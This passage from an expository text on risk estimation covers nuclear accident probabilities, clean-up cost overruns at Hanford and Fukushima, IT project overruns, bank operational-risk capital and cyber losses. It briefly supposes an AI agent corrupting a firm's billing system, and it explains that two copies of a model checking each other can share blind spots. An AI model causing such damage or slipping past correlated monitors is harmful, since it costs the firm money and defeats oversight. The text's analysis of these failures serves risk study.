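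where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. Each row of the table above is one triplet. Sorting the rows by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst row upwards gives an exceedance curve.

Kaplan and Garrick then separated two ideas that people often call probability. Frequency is how often an event would happen if the plant could run for millions of years. Probability is how confident an analyst is about that frequency. An analyst who is unsure of the frequencies should draw a family of curves and attach a probability to each.

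Suppose an analyst of the plant with two generators is 90% confident that the failures are independent and sees a 10% chance that the flood is a real problem. The frequency of losses above $1 billion is one in 500,000 on the first curve and one in 46,000 on the second. The weighted average is one in 250,000, twice the figure the analyst considers most likely. An engineer who wants 95% confidence of not underestimating the frequency has to use the second curve.

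Critics of WASH-1400 had also objected that no list of scenarios can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding one row to the list for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. They would estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, using the fact that no such accident has happened yet. But the row also needs a figure for damage, and years without an accident provide no information about how much damage one would do.

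### Predicted and observed core damage

The 2018 database lists five commercial reactors that have suffered core damage: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) gives regional totals that add up to about 13,900 years of reactor operation from 1980 to 2014. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number of core melts over those years is 0.7, but there were four, in the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents.

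Whether this refutes the estimate depends on how one counts Fukushima. If the rate was one in 20,000, the chance of four or more independent melts was 0.6%, but the chance of two or more accidents was 15%. The second test is fairer because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. WASH-1400 also covered only American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was not one of them. But starting the count in 1980 leaves out Three Mile Island, an American reactor of the type Rasmussen's team had studied.

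Other counts give much higher rates. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes a rate of one major accident every 642 reactor-years in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, based on 23 accidents. The 2018 database's much shorter list leaves out experimental and military reactors, and cases where less than 1% of the core melted.

After Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments gave far lower accident rates than the historical record. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner, feared this comparison was oversimplified. Assessed rates of core damage can indeed differ between plants by a factor of 100. Near misses provide better evidence that the assessments are incomplete. According to the 2018 paper, 30% of the significant near misses at US plants between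 2000 and 2010 followed sequences of events that the plants' assessments had not included.

### The distribution of accident costs

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette studied the costs of nuclear accidents as well as their rates. They used press reports, company filings and published research to list 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 at reactors, mines, fuel plants and other nuclear sites. They counted an accident if it killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The cost of each accident included property damage, evacuation, clean-up, lost output, fines and $6 million for each death. Fukushima cost $166 billion by this measure, about 60% of the total for all 174.

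Nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million had become rarer, falling to about two or three a year per 1,000 reactors. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail became heavier. Costs since 1980 fitted a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of about 0.55, so the mean was infinite. Wheatley and colleagues had to assume a maximum cost to get a finite mean.

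| Largest possible accident | Mean cost per accident | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Fukushima ($166 billion) | $1.5 billion | $8 billion |
| 10 times Fukushima | $5.4 billion | $54 billion |
| 100 times Fukushima | $20 billion | $349 billion |

About one such accident happens worldwide each year, so the middle column also approximates the expected annual loss. The analyst has to choose the row because the data show no sign of a maximum.

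The mean may not be infinite. When Wheatley and colleagues fitted distributions to accidents from the whole period, a lognormal fitted well and a simple Pareto fitted badly. The lognormal implies a mean of about $2.4 billion for accidents above $20 million, without assuming a maximum loss. Some nuclear experts also reject fitting distributions to past accidents at all, because operators change their plants after every accident and the earlier plants no longer exist in the same form. Wheatley and colleagues replied that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their clients learn too.

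The costs are also uncertain. Two of the three researchers helped to build the 2018 database and described its quality as much higher than that of the earlier one. It puts Chernobyl at $213–356 billion, up from $32 billion, and Three Mile Island at $110–225 billion, up from $2.8 billion. Most of the increase for Three Mile Island is the cost of safety improvements at other plants, which were arguably worth the money. Fukushima's share of all costs drops to about a third. The three largest accidents are then broadly similar in cost, which weakens the case for an infinite mean.

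Forecasts from such data are unstable. The 2015 paper gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) used 216 events and gave a range of 60 to 150 years. They noted that they had not counted the harm from burning more fossil fuels if reactors closed. A nuclear safety budget needs to include both this harm and the risk of accidents, since closing a reactor can also kill people.

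### The Space Shuttle and the rule of three

NASA, the US space agency, had an even wider disagreement about the Space Shuttle. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA analysts later estimated that the risk had been roughly one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 by the end of the programme. In all, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

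Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe was almost 100% on the managers' estimate of the risk, 79% on the engineers' and 8% on the later analysts' figure of one in ten. Those 24 flights were therefore compatible with estimates that differed by a factor of 10,000.

A simple formula shows how little a clean record can rule out. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of

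p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Twenty-four safe flights put the risk below about one in eight. The summary of WASH-1400 called it significant that American reactors had run for 200 reactor-years without a melt, but that record ruled out only rates above 1.5% a year, 300 times the study's own estimate.

The rule bounds only the frequency of failures. A bound on the expected loss is 3/n multiplied by the mean loss per failure, and that mean can't be estimated from a record without failures. Suppose a country has operated reactors for 300 reactor-years without an accident costing $20 million or more. By the rule, the accident rate is below 1% a year. Using the mean costs in the table above, the bound on expected loss is $15 million per reactor-year if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, but $205 million if an accident could be 100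 times worse. The country would need about 4,000 accident-free reactor-years to lower the second bound to $15 million. With an exponent of 0.55 and no maximum loss, the bound is infinite however long the record is.

### Six levels of treatment, and AI

Few decisions need a full family of curves. In 1996, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, distinguished six levels of detail in treating uncertainty. The right-hand column applies them to the plant with two generators.

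| Level | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identify the hazard | The fuel could melt |
| 1 | Worst case | $200 billion |
| 2 | Plausible upper bound | $5 billion, if the analyst considers a containment failure too unlikely |
| 3 | Best estimate | $1 million, the most likely cost of a power loss |
| 4 | One risk curve | The curve for independent failures |
| 5 | Family of risk curves | One curve with the flood and one without |

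Level 0 is enough if the remedy is cheap, since nobody needs a probability to justify moving a generator upstairs for a few thousand dollars. But if a large safety budget depends on whether a shared cause exists, only level 5 shows how much money is at stake.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a way to apply these methods to AI. Assessors sample widely from a system's possible hazards, trace causal chains forwards to harms and backwards to causes, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also adapt fault and event trees. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, which also models AI-assisted cyberattacks. They stress that a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities is only one input to a risk estimate, which also needs a path from the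 capability to the harm.

They also identify the main obstacle, which is that an AI model's behaviour emerges from training, so its developers can't list its parts and assign a failure rate to each. Engineers build a reactor from parts that they designed and can test separately. Fault trees are easier to apply to the safeguards around a model, but failures can share a cause there too. Suppose a company uses a second copy of a model to check the first, and each copy misses 1% of dangerous errors. An analyst who assumes independence will expect one error in 10,000 to get past both. If both copies miss the same errors, the true figure is one in 100.

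## Clean-up and repair costs at Hanford, Fukushima and in large IT projects

The cost of repairing an accident's damage can stay uncertain for decades, even though the accident's probability no longer needs to be estimated. The US and Japanese governments have published long series of cost estimates for Hanford and Fukushima, two of the world's most expensive clean-ups. Researchers have also compared thousands of estimates for ordinary software work with the final costs.

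### Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State produced nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for American nuclear weapons. It still has 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in underground tanks, most of them prone to leaking. The US Department of Energy (DOE) regularly estimates the cost of the remaining clean-up in a lifecycle report.

| Report | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low |
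|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $114.8 billion | (single figure) | |
| 2015 | $110.2 billion | (single figure) | |
| 2016 | $103.5 billion | $107.7 billion | 1.04 |
| 2019 | $323.3 billion | $677.0 billion | 2.1 |
| 2022 | $300.2 billion | $640.6 billion | 2.1 |
| 2025 | $364.0 billion | $589.4 billion | 1.6 |

The Department of Energy's 2013 and 2015 figures for Hanford already included an allowance for future clean-up decisions. Between 2013 and 2016 the estimate fell by roughly the cost of three years' work, so it must have looked reliable. By 2019, the low estimate was three times the earlier high estimate.

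Most of the increase was for tank waste. Its estimated cost rose from $53.5 billion to between $221 billion and $518 billion, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *DOE Dramatically Hikes Estimates for Hanford Cleanup Costs* (2019). *2019 Hanford Lifecycle Cost Report* (Burright, 2019), a briefing for Oregon's Hanford board, lists two other large increases. The estimated cost of finishing the plant that will turn the waste into glass rose from $1.5 billion to $18.5 billion, and that of sitewide services rose from $1.2 billion to $20.4 billion. The three items account for over 90% of the rise in the low estimate.

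The 2019 high estimate, which Burright described as a "worst case", included some risks that DOE considered likely. DOE thought it "very likely" that it would have to replace part or all of the facility for the most radioactive waste. It also saw a high likelihood that an essential evaporator would fail and that the main treatment buildings would be less efficient than planned. The low estimate left these costs out, so the true cost was much more likely to be above it than below it.

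The 2022 report lowered both the low and high cost estimates, but the low estimate still relied on technical assumptions that "have not been proven to be implementable", in the report's words as quoted by Exchange Monitor. The estimated cost of tank waste alone ranged from $219 billion to $527 billion, according to *An Unrealistic, Misleading Snapshot of the Scope, Schedule, and Cost* by Hanford Challenge, a group that campaigns on the clean-up. That $308 billion difference accounts for 90% of the gap between the low and high totals.

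In 2025 the low estimate of Hanford's remaining clean-up cost rose by $64 billion and the high estimate fell by $51 billion. Cary, in *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site*, attributed the rise to inflation, which increased base operating costs by 20%, and to work missing from the 2022 report, including the final disposal of eight old reactors. Reactor disposal and long-term monitoring together cost only about $11 billion, so higher operating costs probably explain much more of the rise.

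The high estimate fell because DOE and Washington State agreed in 2024 to mix some of the less radioactive tank waste into a concrete-like grout instead of turning it all into glass. The American Nuclear Society's news item *GAO* puts the cost of grout at $20 to $45 a gallon, before transport and disposal, and the cost of glass at about $1,400. At those prices, treating 24 million gallons would cost at most $1.1 billion with grout, compared with $34 billion with glass. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) estimates that grouting Hanford's remaining low-activity waste could save up to $210 billion, almost as much as the gap between the 2025 estimates. A large part of the uncertainty is therefore about what regulators will allow, and more engineering data wouldn't remove it.

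The American Nuclear Society's *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion* (2025) reports that DOE now describes its high estimate as an 80% confidence level, which implies a one-in-five chance that the clean-up will cost more than $589 billion. If Burright's description of the 2019 figure was accurate, the 2019 and current high estimates are different quantiles, so the worst case may not have fallen.

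The totals also include inflation up to 2100, which makes them look larger than they are. Cary reports that annual spending would have to peak at $13 billion in 2075 in the high case. At 3% annual inflation, that is about $3 billion in today's dollars, roughly what Congress already provides. GAO's figure for the tank waste is $177 billion in 2024 dollars at 80% confidence, before any savings from the 2024 agreement.

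GAO's figure had risen by $68 billion since its 2022 audit. DOE officials replied that earlier lifecycle estimates had already included the increase, but the headquarters database was out of date. For six of the 13 large activities that GAO examined across the country, headquarters and the sites gave different current estimates. So some of the spread in published figures comes from poor records.

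Cost estimates for smaller clean-up projects have been both too high and too low. GAO lists six such projects that DOE finished between 2021 and 2024. Five cost between 13% and 22% less than initially estimated, saving $188 million in total. The sixth, the demolition of Hanford's Plutonium Finishing Plant, cost $204 million instead of $73 million. This 179% overrun offset 70% of the savings from the other five.

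### Fukushima

The first estimates of the Fukushima accident's cost, made in 2011 and 2012, ranged from ¥5 trillion to ¥5.8 trillion, according to WISE International's *The economic impacts of the Fukushima disaster*. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has since published three sets of figures. The last column of the table shows actual spending, from The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022).

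| ¥ trillion | 2013 estimate | 2016 estimate | 2023 estimate | Spent by March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Decontamination | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Storage of contaminated soil | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Decommissioning the reactors | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 (not revised) | 1.7 |
| Total | 11.0 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 12.1 |

Decommissioning accounted for more than half of the 2016 increase in the Fukushima cost estimate. Toyo Keizai's *Japan Doubles Fukushima Disaster-Related Cost to $188 Billion* reports that industry experts had quadrupled their estimate for dismantling the wrecked reactors. The government said it expected no further increase for now.

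In November 2022, an official again said the cost was unlikely to exceed the estimate and there was no plan to review it. But the government had already spent 90% of its estimate for compensation. A year later METI added ¥1.9 trillion. METI's *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023), a note on the funding of compensation, gives the reasons. New compensation guidelines added about ¥0.5 trillion, higher claims for housing another ¥0.5 trillion, and the release of treated water into the sea about ¥0.3 trillion. The other ¥0.6 trillion was for storing soil from the most contaminated zone, where decontamination had begun in some parts.

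The note covers neither decommissioning nor the decontamination of that zone, which the state pays for separately. The 2023 total in the table therefore assumes that decommissioning will still cost ¥8 trillion. Nearly four-fifths of that sum was unspent in 2022, so decommissioning has both the worst record and the most work left. METI's limit of ¥15.4 trillion for the other three items still held in March 2025. TEPCO's *特別事業計画の変更の概要*, a summary of changes to the plant owner's business plan, put its total request for government aid at ¥13.4 trillion.

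### Cost overruns in IT projects

Hanford and Fukushima are unusual, and their final costs are still unknown. By contrast, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects that were completed between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies. They could divide the actual cost by the estimate for 4,677 of the projects.

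The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and overruns were about as common as underruns. This contradicts earlier, much smaller studies in which most projects ran over. But the average ratio was 1.8, and the largest was about 280, for a small job that was estimated at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates, about 11% of the total. They report an exponent of 2.3 for the density. The tail exponent α is one less, or 1.3, so the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost for these projects is 1.3 × 2/0.3, or 8.7. Multiplying 8.7 by 11% gives 0.9, so these projects account for half of the overall average ratio of 1.8. The other projects finish on budget on average.

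Statistical tests did not reject the Pareto distribution and favoured it over a lognormal. The fitted tail exponent drops below 1 above ratios of about seven, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist, which is a strong conclusion to draw from roughly a hundred projects. Ratios can also mislead a firm budgeting in dollars, since an overrun of 280 times on a $1,500 job is easy to absorb. But the tails for small, medium and large projects were similar, so trivial jobs don't explain the result.

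The sample probably understates the problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues contacted 367 firms, but only 29 agreed to share data. Firms that keep good records may also manage projects better. The data also exclude cancelled projects, many of which had presumably run into serious trouble.

To explain the tail, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a system with 300 components. About half had no links to others, while one had links to 75 and another to 25. In each run, one randomly chosen component overran, and the same overrun spread to every component connected to it, then to those connected to them. After 5,000 runs, the project totals had a Pareto-like tail with an exponent of 1.5. This is a form of the shared-cause problem from reactor safety. The simulation shows that links between components could produce such a tail, but the researchers had no data on the links in real projects. They also let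 a single component overrun by up to 280 times because that was the largest overrun in their data.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting estimates a project's cost from the actual costs of similar past projects, instead of adding up the costs of its parts, as engineers usually do. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presents the method's first practical use, for transport infrastructure, and traces the idea to the research on decisions under uncertainty that won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics.

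*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides the method into five steps. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable projects, sets out the distribution of their results, including the extremes, and makes an intuitive guess at where the new project belongs in that distribution. The forecaster then judges how reliable such guesses are and moves the guess towards the class average. The less reliable the guess, the further the forecaster moves it, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse.

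Suppose an AI agent has corrupted a firm's billing system, and engineers estimate that rebuilding it will cost $10 million. If the firm uses the IT projects above as its reference class, the median cost equals the engineers' estimate, but the expected cost is $18 million. The firm needs about $20 million to be 89% sure of having enough and, based on the fitted tail, about $120 million to be 99% sure.

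The method is only as reliable as the class of past projects it uses. Those IT projects were planned work, finished before AI agents existed, and an emergency rebuild could easily go worse. A narrower class would be more relevant but have fewer cases, which is dangerous when the tail is heavy. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the largest expected overrun grows as the number of projects raised to the power 0.77, so a firm that looks at 50 past rebuilds instead of 500 will typically see a worst case about six times smaller. Finding a class for Hanford is harder still, because hardly any other site has comparable tanks.

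### Bias, error and changes of scope

Flyvbjerg argues that costs overrun because people underestimate them. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the root causes of inaccurate risk assessments are unintentional optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately give low figures to win funding. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that optimism is the main source of bias in small projects, and misrepresentation is the main source in large ones that top managers care about.

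The rival explanations are honest error and changes of scope, and GAO found many examples of both in DOE's clean-up work. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the bedrock under a planned water treatment facility was deeper than expected, so the contractor had to redesign part of the facility. At Hanford, a new order for emptying the tanks added 32 years to the schedule. METI's new compensation guidelines were also a change of scope, since they entitled people to payments that the earlier estimate did not cover.

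An average overrun doesn't prove bias. Managers in the IT study typically gave the "most likely" cost, and in the lognormal example 93% of repairs cost more than that. Choosing the cheapest of several honest bids also produces overruns, because of the optimizer's curse. The median ratio of 1.0 is hard to reconcile with a general bias in IT estimates, although deliberate underestimates could explain some of the extreme cases.

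Successive estimates of the same cost provide another test. If each estimate is the mean given everything known at the time, the expected change at the next revision is zero. Fukushima's total rose every time, and officials twice said that it would not. This suggests that their figures were not means, but there are too few revisions to tell whether the cause was optimism, politics or ignorance. Hanford's estimates have both risen and fallen, though the one very large revision was upward.

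The three explanations can also overlap. GAO reports that the estimate for the West Valley site in New York State assumes the cheapest way of dealing with buried waste, although regulators could require DOE to dig it up. The work could add $1.4 billion to $10.6 billion, depending on the method. If regulators choose an expensive method, the increase will look like a change of scope. But DOE already knows this could happen and could include the extra cost, weighted by its probability, in the expected cost.

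A forecaster who uses a reference class doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the past overruns include the effects of all three causes. The cause matters more for preventing overruns. Penalties for low estimates might deter misrepresentation, but they won't help estimators discover unknown site conditions, such as the depth of the bedrock.

### How large a reserve to hold

Suppose a firm knows the distribution of a repair cost and must set money aside before the bill arrives. If the reserve is too small, each missing dollar costs the firm s, for example because it has to borrow in a hurry or leave systems offline. If the reserve is too large, each idle dollar costs o, such as the return it could have earned elsewhere. For a reserve R and an uncertain repair cost C, the expected penalty is

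s × E[max(C − R, 0)] + o × E[max(R − C, 0)]

Let F(R) be the probability that the repair costs no more than R. Adding one dollar to the reserve saves s if the repair costs more than R, which has a probability of 1 − F(R). Otherwise the extra dollar sits idle and costs o. The firm should keep adding money until the two effects balance:

s(1 − F(R)) = oF(R), so F(R) = s/(s + o)

The best reserve is therefore a quantile of the cost. The table shows the reserves this rule gives for the earlier repair, whose cost has a median of $10 million and a σ of 1.5.

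| Cost of a missing dollar relative to an idle one (s/o) | Quantile to hold | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $10 million |
| 4 | 80% | $35 million |
| 9 | 90% | $68 million |
| 19 | 95% | $118 million |
| 99 | 99% | $328 million |

The mean of $31 million is the best reserve only if a missing dollar costs about 3.4 times as much as an idle one. If a missing dollar costs $4 (s = 4) and an idle one costs $1 (o = 1), the expected penalty is $84 million with the best reserve, $98 million with the median and $126 million with the 95th percentile. Reserving the mean also gives a penalty of about $84 million, so the firm doesn't need to know s and o precisely.

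The spread of costs matters more, especially at high quantiles. If σ is really 2, the 80th percentile rises from $35 million to $54 million, but the 99th percentile more than triples, to about $1 billion. The rule still gives a finite reserve even if the mean cost is infinite, as it may be for the worst IT projects, because every distribution has quantiles.

A reserve at DOE's 80% confidence level for Hanford would be the right size if each missing dollar cost four times as much as each idle one. As Cary notes, lower funding raises the total bill at Hanford because DOE has to pay for security, utilities and leak prevention for more years. However, DOE doesn't hold a reserve of that size and depends on what Congress provides each year.

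If the firm sets aside $35 million, one repair in five will still cost more than that, and the average shortfall in those cases is $79 million. The rule treats every missing dollar as equally harmful. If a large shortfall would bankrupt the firm, the last missing dollar does far more harm than the first, and the firm needs a larger reserve than the rule gives.

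## Bank capital and losses larger than any on record

If a single loss could bankrupt a firm, it needs a reserve at a much higher quantile than 80% or 90%. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, large banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital would cover all but the worst year in a thousand. No bank had more than a few decades of usable records. In 2016 the Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that wrote the agreement, proposed abolishing the models.

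### The loss distribution approach

The rule covered operational risk, which the Basel II text in Better Regulation's *V. Operational Risk* defines as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from external events. This includes fraud, computer failures and lawsuits, but not bad strategy or a damaged reputation. Banks had three ways to calculate the capital they needed. Two applied fixed percentages to a bank's income, and the third, the advanced measurement approach, let a bank use its own model. The Basel Committee required a bank using its own model to satisfy its supervisor that it had a sound system, enough resources to run it, and directors who were actively involved in overseeing it.

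The capital had to match the 99.9% quantile of the bank's total loss in a year. Bankers call a quantile used in this way value at risk, or VaR. A common way to estimate it was the loss distribution approach:

1. Estimate how many losses occur in a year, usually with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate.
2. Estimate the distribution of the size of a single loss.
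3. Combine the two in a Monte Carlo simulation of, say, a million years, drawing the number of losses in each year and then their sizes.
4. Find the total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeds.

Suppose a bank has recorded 50 losses above $1 million in five years, or ten a year. The true rate is probably between 7 and 13 a year, which is accurate enough, but the sizes of the losses are much harder to estimate. When losses are heavy-tailed, a catastrophic year is nearly always the result of one catastrophic loss. At ten losses a year, estimating the worst year in a thousand therefore means estimating the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds, and the bank has records of only 50. In *Uphill struggle*, Giulio Mignola argued that meeting the 99.9% standard was impossible.

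### Fitting a distribution to the largest losses

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, offers a way to extrapolate. For most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the loss, y is the excess over the threshold, β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail exponent α is 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. The mean excess is β/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

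An analyst discards losses below a threshold, which contain little information about the tail, and fits ξ and β to the rest. If the threshold is too low, the formula doesn't hold, and if it is too high, too few losses remain.

The table applies the formula, with β set at $1 million, to the bank that has ten losses a year above $1 million. The last column gives the amount that one in 10,000 of these losses exceeds, which is close to the 99.9% quantile of the annual total.

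| Shape ξ | Tail exponent α | Mean size of a loss | Capital for the 99.9% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | $4.3 million | $0.9 billion |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | $11 million | $4.4 billion |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | infinite | $23 billion |

The bank can't tell which of these rows is correct. The standard error of the usual (maximum likelihood) estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n losses, or 0.27 for 50 losses and a true ξ of 0.9. The values of ξ in the top and bottom rows are both within one standard error of the middle value, yet the capital requirements in those two rows differ by a factor of 25. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, the bank would need about 1,400 losses, which would take 140 years to collect. By then its business would have changed so much that the early losses would no longer be relevant.

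### Expected shortfall and infinite means

VaR also gives no information about how bad the worst years are. Two banks can have the same 99.9% quantile even if one would lose slightly more than that in a worse year and the other a hundred times more. Expected shortfall does distinguish them, because it is the average of the losses beyond the quantile. For a continuous distribution it is

ES = E[X | X > VaR]

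For a Pareto distribution, expected shortfall equals VaR × α/(α − 1) and is finite only if α exceeds 1. The table shows both measures for a single loss that follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million.

| Tail exponent α | 99.9% VaR | Expected shortfall | Expected shortfall if the bank can lose at most $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $534 million | $5.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
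| 0.9 | $2,154 million | infinite | $10.1 billion |

Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 0.9 quadruples the VaR and makes the expected shortfall infinite, so no amount of capital can equal it.

In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) drew attention to such infinite-mean models after published analyses found extremely heavy tails in banks' operational losses. One of their concerns was diversification. Suppose a bank has two independent units, each facing one loss from the table. The VaR of the two losses together is about 6% less than the sum of their separate VaRs if α is 1.1, as one would expect from spreading risk, but about 8% more if α is 0.9. In the second case, the bank could lower its required capital by calculating it for each unit separately, although its losses would be the same. Even one unit whose losses have an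 infinite mean gives the whole bank an infinite expected loss.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, points out that such models arise from ordinary quantities. If U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. A bank's expected loss from a fraud would therefore be infinite if the loss were $1 million divided by the effectiveness of its controls, and that effectiveness were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

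Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, objected that a bank can't lose more than its entire value. They developed a method for estimating tail risk when the maximum loss is remote but finite. The last column of the table uses a simpler method, counting any loss above $50 billion as $50 billion. Both averages are then finite, but the one for α = 0.9 is still four times the other, and it rises to $17.8 billion if the cap is raised to $500 billion. A cap is reasonable for a bank's shareholders, who can't lose more than they own, but not for the public, because a failing bank can do more damage to its customers and the economy than the bank was worth.

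### The end of the banks' own models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) said that the internal models were so complex, and modelling practices so varied, that nobody could compare one bank's result with another's. It said this had "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios", the standard measure of a bank's strength. Few people seem to have defended the internal models. In *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, the committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, said that views on them "largely converge in the same direction".

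The instability of the tail probably explains much of the variation, although the committee did not include infinite means among its stated reasons. Two competent teams could choose different thresholds for the same losses and get very different amounts of capital. A bank also had an obvious interest in choosing the model that required less.

The Basel Committee (2016) proposed one standardised method to replace both the internal models and the simpler approaches. The European Banking Federation (2016), in *EBF final response to the BCBS consultative*, described it as a "single non-model-based method" that combines an indicator of the bank's business with its own loss record. In the final version, adopted in December 2017, the capital of a larger bank is

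BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

where BIC, the business indicator component, is 12% to 18% of a measure of the bank's income. LC, the loss component, is 15 times its average annual operational loss over the past ten years. If LC equals BIC, the bank holds exactly BIC. With no losses in ten years it still holds 54% of BIC, and with an LC ten times BIC it holds only about twice BIC.

The formula is easy to check and hard to manipulate, and neither a lucky decade nor one huge loss changes the result much. But it no longer estimates a quantile, so a bank that follows it doesn't know whether its capital would cover the worst year in a hundred or in ten thousand.

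### Cyber losses and blockchain thefts

Insurers who sell cover against cyberattacks still have to model the tail to set a price. Peters and colleagues tested how much the price depends on the model, using 3,792 losses from the Advisen database. Many of the estimators they compared are versions of the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The reciprocal of that average is the estimate of α. The analyst must choose k, and the estimate can change a great deal with that choice.

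Peters and colleagues also used trimmed versions, which leave out the very largest losses, because a huge sum in a news report or a lawsuit may never be paid. In their data, the 668 losses in the information sector had a median of about $38,000 and a mean of $12 million, but the largest was $5 billion, or 62% of the total. Without it, the mean falls to $4.6 million. An insurer that removed the $5 billion loss would underestimate the expected loss by more than half if that loss was real, and an insurer that kept it would charge far too much if it was not.

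Peters and colleagues turned the estimates into premiums by calculating the price at which a risk-averse insurer is no worse off for selling the policy. As with bank capital, the same losses led to opposite conclusions depending on the modelling approach, with cover ranging from affordable to so expensive that the risk was uninsurable.

Thefts from decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run as software on blockchains, provide a newer set of losses. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and focused on 601 technical exploits that emergency controls, such as freezing an account, might have stopped. These exploits cost $9.6 billion in total, and fewer than 50 of them caused about 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon fitted a power law, a distribution with a Pareto tail, and reported an exponent of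 about 1.33.

Elem and Talmon took a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as confirmation of the fit, but the result they report is evidence against the fit. The test measures D, the largest gap between the share of recorded losses below any given amount and the share that the fitted distribution predicts. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the losses came from the fitted distribution, so a small p-value indicates a bad fit. They report D = 0.150 and p < 0.001. If the test covered all 601 losses, any gap above about 0.056 would be enough to reject the power law at the usual 5% level.

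Elem and Talmon also don't specify whether 1.33 is the tail exponent or the exponent of the density, which is one higher. If it is the tail exponent, the mean loss is finite, at about four times the minimum, and the largest 50 of 601 losses should make up about 55% of the expected total, compared with 80% in the data. If it is the density exponent, the tail exponent is 0.33, the mean is infinite, and the single largest loss should account for about two-thirds of the total or more. The thefts they describe individually are much smaller shares of the total. The $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge, for example, is less than 7%.

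The losses are clearly very concentrated, but neither version of the exponent is safe to use in a budget. A better analysis would fit only the losses above a high threshold and test that fit. The total also depends heavily on which incidents are included. Elem and Talmon left out ten failures, such as the collapse of the Terra and Luna cryptocurrencies, because no emergency control could have prevented them. That makes sense for their question, but an investor estimating expected losses would have to include those ten cases, which account for $61.8 billion, or 78% of the losses from all 705 incidents.

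### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

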